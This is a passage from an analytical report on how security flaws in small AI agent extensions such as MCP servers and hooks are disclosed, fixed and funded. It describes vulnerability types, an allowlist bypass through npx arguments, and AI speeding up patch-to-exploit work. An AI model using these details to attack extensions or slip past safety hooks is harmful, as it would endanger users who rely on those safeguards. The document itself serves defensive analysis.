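A lone author can use AI to write tests, update dependencies and fix bugs that would otherwise wait for months. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey estimated that AI cuts the time they spend writing code by 52% on average, and Zorz puts the saving for review at more than 40%. But 21% said AI made their work slower on the most complex tasks. Carter concludes that solo developers and small teams often benefit immediately, while pressure grows on larger projects.

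Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »* reports that 66% of respondents used the time they saved with AI to deal with technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change. It also reports that 63% used it to build new features, which add code that someone will have to maintain. Respondents estimated their own savings and may have forgotten some of the time they spent correcting the AI.

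AI can also do maintenance directly. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz's article on the ACM authors. Some of those projects were very large. A maintainer still has to accept each fix, and an abandoned extension has nobody to do that.

*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) examines 151 repositories whose developers acknowledge using generative AI, and finds no general increase in code churn, the amount of code developers change or replace. This is some evidence against the fear that AI fills projects with code that developers soon have to rewrite. But churn would also stay low if nobody noticed the flaws in the code. The study also dates from July 2025, and coding agents have become much more capable since then.

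Other evidence suggests that developers accept code they don't understand. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 work with their own tools. Of the 116, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Both figures sound worse than they are, because a single occasion is enough to count, and most programmers could probably say the same about a colleague's code.

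Developers who read AI-written code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Developers understood code better when they had written it themselves or when it followed their team's conventions, and seniority made little difference. An author working alone has no team conventions to rely on, so careful reading matters even more when an AI wrote the code.

Latif and colleagues also found that teams write instruction files for their agents but rarely check whether the files work. They cite an analysis of 238 skill files in which more than 99% departed from at least one recommended practice, and authors seldom fixed the problems later. Many of these departures may be harmless, but a skill's author could easily publish one without testing what the agent does with it.

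Whether AI gives a lone author more capacity for review depends on how they use the time it saves. For example, an author might spend three hours a week writing code and one hour reading it over. If AI cuts writing time by 52% and the author uses all the savings to write more, they will produce about 2.1 times as much code. If AI also cuts reading time by 40%, the same hour of reading will cover about 1.7 times as much. About a fifth of the new code would then go unread, even if the author used to read everything. To read all of their code within the same four hours, they would have to move about 11 minutes a week from writing to reading.

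## What happens when someone reports a flaw

Suppose a user notices that a small MCP server, written by one person, can read files outside its permitted folder. Keeping quiet leaves the flaw in place, while posting about it publicly alerts attackers at the same time as the author. Coordinated disclosure can avoid both outcomes, but it depends on the author at almost every step.

### Seven steps and how each can fail

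| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong in a one-person project |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The user finds a private address or reporting form | The project has neither |
| Private notice | The user explains the flaw and how to reproduce it | The author misses the message or has abandoned the project |
| Confirmation | The author reproduces the flaw and agrees that it is a vulnerability | The author can't judge it, or considers the behaviour intended |
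| Fix | The author changes the code and tests the change | The change stops the reported attack but not a variation of it |
| Release | The author publishes a new version wherever people install the server | The fix stays in the repository while the registry serves the old version |
| CVE | The author or user requests an identifier, which databases and scanners then pick up | Nobody requests one, or it arrives weeks late |
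| Update | People install the new version | They never hear about it, or they run a copy or fork |

Even if each of the seven steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all seven would succeed in only 48% of cases. A missing CVE delays warnings but doesn't stop the fix, whereas the process ends if the report never reaches the author. An author can also read the report and decline to act, as Anthropic did with its archived SQLite server.

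### Response times for 53 flaws

The most detailed figures on responses come from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a July 2026 study of 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Its researchers sorted the developers' reactions into four groups:

| Reaction | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority mitigation | 33 | 62.3% |
| Reply without mitigation | 9 | 17.0% |
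| Low-priority mitigation | 8 | 15.1% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

The researchers took these categories from earlier work and don't explain what separates high priority from low. The two mitigation groups together contain 41 flaws, which developers took 37.3 days on average to fix. Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. Developers never addressed another 12 flaws, so 16 of 53 (30%) had no working fix.

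One incomplete fix was in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. The server would fetch any address it was given, including pages on a private network that outsiders shouldn't see. A contributor added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check was minimal and had the same loopholes as the project it came from. A second reviewer might have noticed this before release. The average fix in the study changed 203.6 lines across 3.3 files, although a few very large fixes could account for much of that.

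The 12 unaddressed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. This understates how long they lasted, because all 12 were still open. A flaw reported 30 days before the cutoff counts as 30 days, even if the author takes another year to fix it or never does.

The 37.3-day average is also too low as an estimate of how long a fix takes, since it leaves out every fix that came after the cutoff. A simple correction is to divide the total time that all 53 flaws were open by the number of fixes:

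(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) ÷ 41 ≈ 64 days

This assumes that an open flaw is equally likely to be fixed on any day. That is probably too optimistic for projects whose authors have lost interest, so the true average may be even longer.

The researchers' sampling probably makes developers look more responsive than they are. They took 35 flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, so someone had already pursued each one at least far enough to get a CVE. The other 18 came from public issues in the study's sample of 100 popular server projects. If someone emailed the developer of a nine-star server and never heard back, neither source would include the case.

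The researchers also measured fix times from the first public report to the developer's code change. This leaves out any private discussion before the report and any wait for a release after the change. A developer who spent three months preparing a fix in private, then published it together with the advisory, would appear to have fixed the flaw at once.

### Authors whom nobody can reach

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers reachable over the internet and filed 68 security advisories in about ten weeks. Most of the server authors were individuals. Many had no security policy, no contact for reports and no procedure for handling them.

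Padilla reported most flaws through GitHub's private advisories. If a project didn't accept private reports, the fallback was to open an issue in its repository. Anyone can read an issue in a public repository, so the finder may have to give up secrecy to get the author's attention.

Some authors fixed the flaw within 24 hours, and others didn't reply for weeks. Some had abandoned their repositories while the servers were still running. Padilla postponed publishing response rates and repair times because many of the 90-day embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy, had not ended.

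The published advisories give a rough idea of the response rate. Padilla had published 19 of the 68, each after either a maintainer's acknowledgement or the end of the 90 days. Ten weeks is only 70 days, so if Padilla finished the paper soon afterwards, most of the 19 must have followed an acknowledgement. In that case, at least about a quarter of the reports had received a response. The true share could be much higher, because maintainers working on a fix have good reason to keep the advisory private.

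Servers also disappear. Of the 464 that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had stopped responding three days later. This doesn't mean that anyone repaired the code. Someone who finds a flaw could spend a week looking for the owner of a server that no longer exists, while the same code runs at another address.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* describes similar trouble in 2025. The researchers couldn't find public contact details for several owners of affected servers, so they reported the problems to mcp.so, the registry that listed them, and included a list of servers whose entries exposed passwords or access tokens. The registry never replied. When the researchers later collected the data again, they found only one GitHub token, which had expired. Either the registry or the owners had apparently acted, even though the report got no reply.

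They also reported a flaw in the code editor Cursor. If two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor could run a different tool from the one the AI model had chosen. Cursor's developers acknowledged this but disagreed about what kind of problem it was, classing it as a functional issue. Someone who gets such an answer can do little except publish the finding.

### What the CVE records leave out

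GitHub assigns CVEs for many of the advisories on its site. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, says that an assignment used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026), so he publishes fixes with the note "CVE-PENDING". Until the CVE is assigned, a tool that looks for CVEs can't warn anyone who still has the old version.

Even a full set of CVE records is little help in judging how well disclosure works. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 records up to February 2026 that mentioned MCP, and kept 24 after removing duplicates, incomplete records and the many entries in which the letters stood for something else. Of these, 20 gave only the year of disclosure, so they could not be used to calculate response times.

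Only 11 of the 24 flaws were in MCP servers, and the rest were in client programs and software kits. The researchers who studied the 53 flaws ran a similar search in the same month and counted 35 in open-source servers alone. The two teams used different criteria, but their counts differed threefold on nearly the same records, so users can learn little about the safety of these servers from a count of CVEs.

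Users also need to know which version contains the fix. He et al. describe a flaw in MCP's TypeScript software kit, ready-made code that developers use to build servers. They write that the flaw was present up to and including version 1.25.1, but also that version 1.25.1 fixed it. These statements can't both be true, so a developer with that version would have to look elsewhere to find out whether to update.

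Fixing a flaw in a software kit can protect many projects, but each project stays vulnerable until its author adopts the new version and publishes a release. If the author has stopped maintaining the project, the flaw stays in it even if the kit's maintainers fixed the kit quickly.

### Two flaws in ComfyUI-Manager

Disclosure can also lead to a quick fix. Doyensec told the maintainers of ComfyUI-Manager on 11 March 2025 that strangers could bypass the program's list of permitted custom nodes. The maintainers changed the code the next day and released version 3.31 the day after. Doyensec rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity, which may have helped, and explained in detail how the faulty check worked.

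Doyensec's advisory gives the release date of the fixed version but still lists the flaw's status as "Open" and its CVE as not yet assigned. A user who checked only the status would think there was no fix.

A researcher at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab reported another flaw in the program. The Manager kept its settings in a folder that ComfyUI's web interface exposed, so on a server open to the internet, an outsider could lower the Manager's security level or add a malicious source of nodes. According to OSV's *ComfyUI-Manager has an Unprotected Alternate Channel (CWE-420)*, version 3.38 fixed this, and installations that accept only local connections were not at risk.

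This fix was harder because it involved two programs. The new version of the Manager moves its settings to a protected folder, but only ComfyUI 0.3.76 or later can protect that folder. If a user updates the Manager alone, it switches to its strictest security level and blocks new installations until the user updates ComfyUI too. This probably annoyed some users, but without the block they could have believed that updating the Manager had made them safe.

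The change to the Manager added 780 lines across 13 files. It also raises any security level below "normal" to "normal", because an attacker might already have lowered it. An author working alone could easily have moved the folder and forgotten settings that someone had already changed.

The ComfyUI-Manager flaw has a CVE number from 2025, but OSV didn't publish its record for the Python package until 13 July 2026. A scanner that relied on this record would probably have warned users months late. ComfyUI-Manager is popular and has responsive maintainers and a clear version history, so such delays are likely to be worse for smaller projects.

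### Whose flaw is it? OX Security and Anthropic

A report can also stall because the finder and the recipient disagree about who should fix the flaw. In April 2026, the security company OX Security publicly criticised Anthropic over the MCP software kits. The dispute concerns how an application starts a local MCP server. The kit runs a command stored in the application's settings. If the application lets strangers change those settings, for example through a web page without a login, they can run any command on the machine.

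OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in the kits' design. The company asked Anthropic to limit what the kits will run, either to a list of permitted commands or to what a manifest declares. It argues that either change alone would protect every project built on the kits.

Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected, the design was a secure default, and developers were responsible for checking any input that reaches it. Anthropic did not object when OX said it would publish. OX's summary may leave out some of Anthropic's reasoning.

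Anthropic has a good argument on the narrow technical question. A function for starting programs has to run commands, and the kit can't distinguish the machine owner's commands from a stranger's, but the application's developer can. A reader who develops agent software made a related point in a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The reader argued that restricting the command that starts a server achieves nothing if an attacker wrote both, because the attacker can put the malicious code in the server.

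One of OX's remedies, a list of permitted commands built into the kits, could be bypassed. Upsonic, which OX lists among the affected products, already had such a list, and OX got around it by adding arguments to npx and npm, programs that can download and run JavaScript packages.

OX is more persuasive about the practical consequences. It made over 30 separate disclosures, and its table of ten affected products lists three as patched, one as having a warning and six as only reported. A safer default in the software kits might not have stopped a determined attacker, but it could have prevented some developers from making the same mistake. He and colleagues make a similar argument about such kits in general.

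The scale of the problem is uncertain. OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances doesn't show how many of them let a stranger change the settings. OX also sells a product that detects the pattern. OX's table gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number and lists DocsGPT as patched, though Tom's Hardware lists it as unpatched.

On balance, the flaw is mainly in the applications that accept commands from strangers, though Anthropic could make it harder to introduce. Whoever is right, Anthropic isn't going to change the kit, so anyone who built a small application on it has to find out about the problem and add a check. They may not know whom to ask for help, because the Linux Foundation has governed the protocol since December 2025 while Anthropic still maintains the kits.

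### How long a flaw can stay secret

Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argues in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that AI has greatly shortened how long an embargo can keep a flaw from attackers. In August, he fixed a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, that could expose files outside the intended folder. Minutes after he opened a public pull request with the fix, his own web server received probes that matched the flaw. He also found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit it from only a rough idea of the flaw.

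The probes arrived after the fix was public, so they are evidence that the time between publishing a fix and releasing a new version has become dangerous. They don't show that a private embargo would have failed. Automated attackers try this kind of request on web servers all the time, so the timing may be partly a coincidence.

The experiment with the agents is more relevant to private embargoes, because it suggests that a leaked hint could be enough. But Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, and may have given his agents a better hint than an attacker would get from a rumour. He also describes only one flaw, of a very common kind. A proper test would give agents vague descriptions of many flaws, written by people who don't know the details, and compare their results with those of agents that get no hint.

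A public fix can reveal the flaw it repairs even if its author doesn't mention security. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a case in which someone saw a change to Linux, worked out which flaw it repaired and published a working exploit on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that a researcher used a language model to build an exploit from security patches for React, a popular web framework, in half an hour. Experienced specialists used to need days to do this.

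Several people may find the same flaw independently. The Decoder quotes a worker who sorts security reports as saying that once someone uses AI to find a flaw, nearly identical reports follow within days. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaw, some attackers have probably found it too.

Stanley (2026) wrote on a security mailing list in April that he was tempted to stop using embargoes for any flaw found with a language model. Others objected, arguing among other things that public AI services are slow and expensive, so a second person is far from certain to find the same flaw. Stanley moderated his position, saying he would keep advising colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using shared AI services for work on secret flaws.

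A 90-day embargo offers little protection if attackers can find the flaw in a day, but a small extension's author can't meet a much shorter deadline if they take weeks to respond. Publishing the flaw without a fix helps users only if they hear about it and can remove the extension or switch off the dangerous feature.

The most practical change is probably to prepare the fix in private and publish it with the new release, so that attackers can't study it before users can install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy calls for faster patching and releases. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists Madhavapeddy's other proposals as private development and virtual patching, in which a network service blocks attacks before users have updated. Virtual patching can help a public MCP server, but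 a hook on someone's laptop has no such service in front of it.

Secrecy matters less for gaps in a safeguard against accidents, which CC Safety Net already asks people to report in public.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes part of this process a legal duty for manufacturers, meaning people or companies that supply software or connected devices under their own name in the course of a commercial activity. A free product can still count as commercial. As adopted in 2024, the Act's reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other requirements from 11 December 2027.

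Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have their own reporting schedule. A flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting doesn't trigger these deadlines, so most of the flaw reports described in this section would not have triggered them.

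The law has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, but they don't face fines under the law. Their reporting duty appears to begin in December 2027, because the article that extends reporting to them isn't among those that take effect early.

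These rules don't cover an author who shares an extension without any commercial activity, and accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't make the work commercial. They also don't cover someone who only contributes code to another person's project. A steward has to be a legal entity, so an individual can't become one by maintaining a popular hook. But an author who sells a premium version of a hook could count as a manufacturer, even when working alone. Very small companies still have to send the 24-hour warning, though they can't be fined for sending it late.

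The law may still affect unpaid authors. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product must report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code of any fix it has developed. Some lone authors will therefore receive a fix with the report, but the law doesn't oblige them to read it or publish a new version.

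## What laboratories and funders have tried and could do

An author who receives a report, or even a finished fix, still needs time and skill to check it. Companies and foundations now pay for some of this work in open-source software, but their measured results come almost entirely from large or popular projects. Most ideas that would suit small extensions are still proposals.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

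In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot in which people checked flaws found by AI before maintainers heard about them. The companies used Codename MDASH, a system of AI models that search code for vulnerabilities. In May, Microsoft described it in *Defense at AI speed* (2026) as a tool for its own engineers and a small group of customers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

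A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and shipped 14 of those fixes in a release, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the findings reached a maintainer. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, the 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours, and 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The time saved was probably less than the difference, because a maintainer can dismiss a duplicate quickly.

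How much work the checking took is less clear. The researchers spent about two days on each project, or 12 days in all. That comes to about an hour per report if the 12 days are their combined working time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked every day. A foundation that wanted to copy the pilot would need to know which is right to work out how many projects it could afford.

The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 55 flaws maintainers would have fixed after an ordinary report. All six projects had also been through a GitHub security training programme for maintainers, so they were better prepared than most. Forty-one of the fixes had not reached users through a release.

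None of the six is a small extension. The closest is FastMCP, a framework that developers use to build MCP servers, so some small servers may benefit indirectly.

### The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund

The training programme is the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund, which GitHub launched in November 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects. According to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), the fund had given $1.38 million to 138 projects with 219 maintainers by February 2026. That is $10,000 a project. A fourth session later in the year added 50 projects and a little over $500,000, bringing the totals to 188 projects and about $1.9 million.

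Each project gets $6,000 during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security checks, after six and twelve months. Maintainers can also consult GitHub's security staff throughout the year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the total of $10,000 would buy 100 hours of a specialist's time, so for many projects the training is probably worth as much as the money.

Over the first three sessions, GitHub counted 191 new CVEs and more than 600 leaked passwords, keys and similar secrets that projects found and dealt with. In the third session, 99% of projects finished with GitHub's core security features switched on. These numbers show that maintainers acted but don't measure how much safer the software became, since more CVEs can result from better searching or just better record-keeping, and switching on a feature may take only minutes. GitHub could learn more from its twelve-month checks if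 it compared the projects with similar applicants it turned down.

This fund has helped community-built AI extensions. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era* (2026) lists two MCP servers in the fourth session, n8n-MCP and Serena. The first helps agents build workflows in the automation program n8n, and the second gives coding agents tools for finding and editing code. Both are popular, so their inclusion doesn't show that an obscure extension would qualify. Anyone can apply, but GitHub describes the fund as support for projects that much other software relies on, and a developer whose hook has nine stars would struggle to make that case.

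OpenClaw also took part, and was invited because it was GitHub's fastest-growing project. Its developers wrote an incident response plan and audited their automated build steps. GitHub doesn't mention any change to how ClawHub reviews skills. Such a change would have affected far more extensions.

GitHub has since promised the fund another $5.5 million, partly in Microsoft Azure cloud credits, according to its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. The credits are of some use to developers whose servers run online, but almost no use to those who write hooks that run on a laptop.

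### Alpha-Omega and the laboratories' programmes

Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, makes larger grants. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) reported that Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of nearly $300,000. It also announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon's cloud division had provided $12.5 million in new funding, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) would manage.

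Michael Winser, a founder of Alpha-Omega, said he wanted to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects. $12.5 million divided among 200,000 projects is about $62 each, which could pay for some automated scanning but not for a person to read the results. Alpha-Omega does fund package registries, and a grant to a registry of extensions looks much more realistic than one to the author of a single hook. The examples its backers gave in March were the Rust Foundation, Node.js and PyPI, all major parts of the software world.

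OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that pairs the company's most capable security models with engineers, who check findings before maintainers see them and then help write fixes. The security firm Trail of Bits does much of the work, and its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 pull requests and 51 public issues across 19 projects in the first week. These figures count what the engineers submitted. The number that maintainers accepted would be a better measure, but one week was too early to report it.

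Maintainers can apply to Trail of Bits for a week of one engineer's time. The application page is addressed to people who maintain "something the world depends on", which would put off most hobbyists. CC Safety Net, which has 148,200 monthly downloads in a single catalogue, might have a chance of being accepted.

Anthropic contributed to the $12.5 million and reports flaws that its models find in open-source projects. On its public dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only when the maintainer has released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. By that standard, the GitHub and Microsoft pilot had 14 successes in mid-November instead of 55. The dashboard's description does not limit it to large projects, but Anthropic has not said that it looks for flaws in hobby extensions.

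Google also contributed, and its *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* mentions older programmes such as Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects. In principle, this could give a lone author someone else to review the code. But the newcomers need experienced mentors, and an author with no spare time can't easily become one.

### The coalitions of 2026

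Companies announced at least five coalitions or joint projects in mid-2026, after new AI models began finding real flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. At OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, security reports and enquiries rose from about nine a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*).

Most of these efforts serve large organisations. Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, is backed by $5 billion and covers software that Red Hat's business customers use. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance comes from a financial industry forum. The security company Chainguard started Athena, and NVIDIA started the Open Secure AI Alliance. The US government announced its own clearing house for vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, in July.

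Akrites is the effort most relevant to extensions. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June with OpenSSF and a group of companies that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is meant to give maintainers one response team instead of dozens of separate bug finders. Each member pays fees and lends one to ten engineers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Twenty members would therefore supply 20 to 200 engineers. By August, before its platform had opened, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates.

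Akrites' members limit the effort to critical software in their founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. They say they will judge it by how many patches people install, which is a stricter test than any used in the results published so far.

| Programme | Help for each project | Main condition | Prospects for a small AI extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | $10,000 and a three-week course | Application or invitation | Two popular MCP servers have taken part |
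| Alpha-Omega | Grants averaging nearly $300,000 | Wide effect on open-source security | Better for a registry than for an author |
| Patch the Planet | One engineer for a week | Many people depend on the project | Poor, unless it is widely used |
| Akrites | Checked reports, fixes, sometimes upkeep | Critical software | Poor |
| Lightwell | Fixes for packages at risk | Red Hat's business customers use it | Poor |

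It makes sense for these funders to begin with software that millions of people use, because one fix there protects more people. But this choice leaves the review of small extensions to the registries and the laboratories whose products load them.

### Correcting or withdrawing sample code

The laboratories could start with their own reference implementations, since many of the copies in circulation come from a few originals. If Anthropic found a flaw in a retired sample server, it could publish a corrected final release, mark the package as deprecated so users see a warning when they install it, and post a notice in every public fork.

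Withdrawing the code without these steps does little. For *I lint-scanned 36 popular MCP servers*, Li (2026) tested several of Anthropic's reference servers in July, more than a year after Anthropic had archived them, because people still widely installed and copied them. Li's program grades how clearly a server describes its tools to a model, not how secure the server is. At least four of the archived servers got an A, so a user who chose by grade could easily pick code that nobody maintains.

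Posting a notice by hand in 5,000 forks, at five minutes each, would take about 420 hours, and a script could do it with little effort. The main objection is that a mass notice also alerts attackers and bothers thousands of people whose forks have no users. Alerting attackers matters less when the flaw is already public, as it was for the SQLite and Postgres servers. A notice to forks would also miss pasted copies of the code. No one has measured how many fork owners would act on a warning, but a laboratory could find out by sending one and checking the forks a month later.

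### Building safeguards into the host application

Many small safeguards exist because the application that loads them lacks the protection they provide. A laboratory could build a guard against destructive commands into its coding agent, have its own security staff test it, and fix it for all users at once. Claude Code usually lets an action go ahead when a safeguard hook crashes, and Anthropic could also make it block the action by default.

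One recent case supports sharing this work. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of five organisations that each had to fix server-side request forgery in an MCP server. This flaw, which Markdownify's first fix only partly removed, lets outsiders use the server to fetch private pages. If teams at Google and JPMorgan got this wrong, a hobbyist probably will too. A well-tested address check in the MCP software kits would save each developer from writing one.

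Authors would still have to use the check. The application that loads a server can't detect which addresses the server fetches unless it also restricts the server's network access. The application is much better placed to guard against dangerous commands, because every command already passes through it.

A built-in guard takes engineering time and draws complaints from users whose work it interrupts. The more serious objection is that a mistake in a shared guard affects all its users at once, whereas separate hooks fail in different ways. Users might also remove a community hook that covered a case the built-in guard misses. Even so, one guard maintained by a paid team is likely to get deeper review than dozens of hooks with one author each. No one has published a comparison of built-in and community guards on the same set of commands, but a laboratory could run one in a few days.

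Laboratories may also have good reasons to refuse. Anthropic declined to adopt the restrictions OX Security proposed for the software kits, and one of them would have been easy to bypass.

### Paying people to review extensions at registries

A laboratory or foundation could pay reviewers to read extensions before a registry lists them. The following illustrative figures use the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May 2026 snapshot and assume 30 minutes for a first review, 10 minutes for each update, four updates a year and a working year of 1,800 hours.

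| Task | Hours | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| Review every skill once | 33,727 | 18.7 |
| Review the 1,000 most-copied skills once | 500 | 0.3 |
| Review a year of updates to every skill | 44,969 | 25.0 |
| Review a year of updates to those 1,000 | 667 | 0.4 |

At $100 an hour, the first review would cost about $3.4 million for the whole registry and $50,000 for the 1,000 most-copied skills. Estimates of this kind usually leave out updates, which under these assumptions cost more each year than the first review. Most skills change little after their first weeks, so the assumed four updates may be too many for a typical skill and too few for a popular one.

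The example also leaves out new uploads. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills at the start of February to 67,453 at the end of May, or about 540 a day. Reviewing them as they arrive, at 30 minutes each, would take about 55 full-time reviewers. The example doesn't count second opinions, appeals or the time needed to run the code either. Half an hour may be enough to review a page of instructions, but it is far too little for a package the size of CC Safety Net.

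There is little evidence that paid review works. A maintainer at the Comfy Registry confirmed the Upscaler-4K malware within hours of a scanner's flag, which shows that a knowledgeable reader can quickly assess a suspicious case. No registry has published a trial in which people read a random sample of new extensions and recorded what the scanners had missed. Such a trial would be a good use of the first $50,000.

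Reviewing the most-copied skills first is sensible for privileged code, but it can miss a safeguard with 200 users who all rely on it. A registry could set aside part of its budget for safeguards, however few people use them. If safeguards made up 1.4% of ClawHub, the share of MCP repositories that focus on security or privacy, there would be about 940. Reading each for half an hour would take about 470 hours. Testing each properly, by trying to get forbidden actions past it, might take four hours, or about two working years in total. The 1.4% comes from a different kind of extension, so the real number could be very different. But the estimate suggests that a single funder could afford to test every safeguard in a large registry, though not every skill.

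### Sending tested patches

When a company's AI finds a flaw, the company could send a fix and a test with the report. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot is the best evidence for this, though its researchers sent checked solutions to maintainers who already knew GitHub's security staff. Maintainers accept fixes from strangers less often. SpiderRating's *We Found and Fixed Security Vulnerabilities in 5 Popular Open-Source Projects* reports that maintainers had accepted five of the 37 pull requests it sent to 28 projects. SpiderRating makes a scanner and would benefit from reporting more successes, so the low figure is fairly credible. Some of the other 32 may have been awaiting an answer or not worth accepting.

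A stranger's patch also needs careful review, because it could contain a mistake or an attack. A lone author who didn't notice the flaw may not be able to tell whether the patch removes it. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new would help, because the author can run it without fully understanding the fix. For a blocking hook, the test could be a list of dangerous commands that the old version let through.

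Sending reports without this help achieves little at scale. In the Akrites announcement, the head of the security company Endor Labs said that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months. His company sells help with fixing them, and many of the reports were probably too new to have led to a fix. Even so, a patch rate several times higher would leave most of the flaws unpatched.

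### Stipends and shared security staff

Paying authors directly is simple, and paid maintainers follow more security practices than unpaid ones, though pay may not be the reason. A $10,000 stipend gives an author working alone more time, but it doesn't provide a second person to review the code. When the Linux Foundation announced its $12.5 million in grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, similarly said that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams.

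Shared staff come closer to providing the missing review. An engineer who spent one 40-hour week on each project, as in Patch the Planet, could cover 45 projects in a year. Stipends of $10,000 for the same projects would cost $450,000, probably more than employing the engineer, and would not guarantee that anyone besides the author read the code. But the engineer couldn't also maintain all 45 projects, so an author with no time would be left with a list of problems. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that companies should contribute both money and people, which seems right for small extensions.

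People who can do this work are scarce. When a company lends an engineer to Akrites, it moves a reviewer from one job to another without adding to the total. Training is slower but increases the number of reviewers, which is a point in favour of GitHub's three-week course.

Funding from the laboratories also carries a risk of dependence. A company could end the programme when its priorities change, leaving authors with users they can no longer support. OX Security said that a flaw lay in Anthropic's own software kit, which a reviewer on Anthropic's payroll might hesitate to do. A pooled fund such as Alpha-Omega reduces both risks but does not remove them, because the seven contributors of the $12.5 million belong to five corporate groups that all sell AI products. Funders could reduce these risks further by committing money for several years and letting reviewers publish their findings without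 approval.

### Adopting or retiring abandoned extensions

Akrites has promised to act as maintainer of last resort when a critical package has no active maintainer, so that a fix can still reach users. It is the only one of these programmes that offers to take over unmaintained packages, and no published results show how well this works. A small skill or custom node is very unlikely to count as critical. Zed Industries did something similar on a smaller scale when it maintained a fork of Anthropic's Postgres server and released the fix that Anthropic hadn't published.

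A registry could organise adoption by asking for volunteers or paying someone to maintain a group of extensions. If each extension took two hours a month, which is a guess, one person could maintain about 75. The commitment would be open-ended. Adoption also creates a security risk, because an attacker can pose as a volunteer and take over an extension that people already trust. The registry would have to check a new maintainer at least as carefully as it checks a new publisher.

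Many abandoned extensions don't deserve this effort. If an extension has a known flaw, an author who doesn't answer and a good substitute, the registry should retire it by stopping new installations, warning existing users and naming the substitute. Adoption makes more sense when people depend on the extension and have nothing to replace it with. Retiring a safeguard takes more care than retiring a formatting tool, because if an update removes a blocking hook, its users may go on giving the agent as much freedom as before.

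### An intermediary for disclosure

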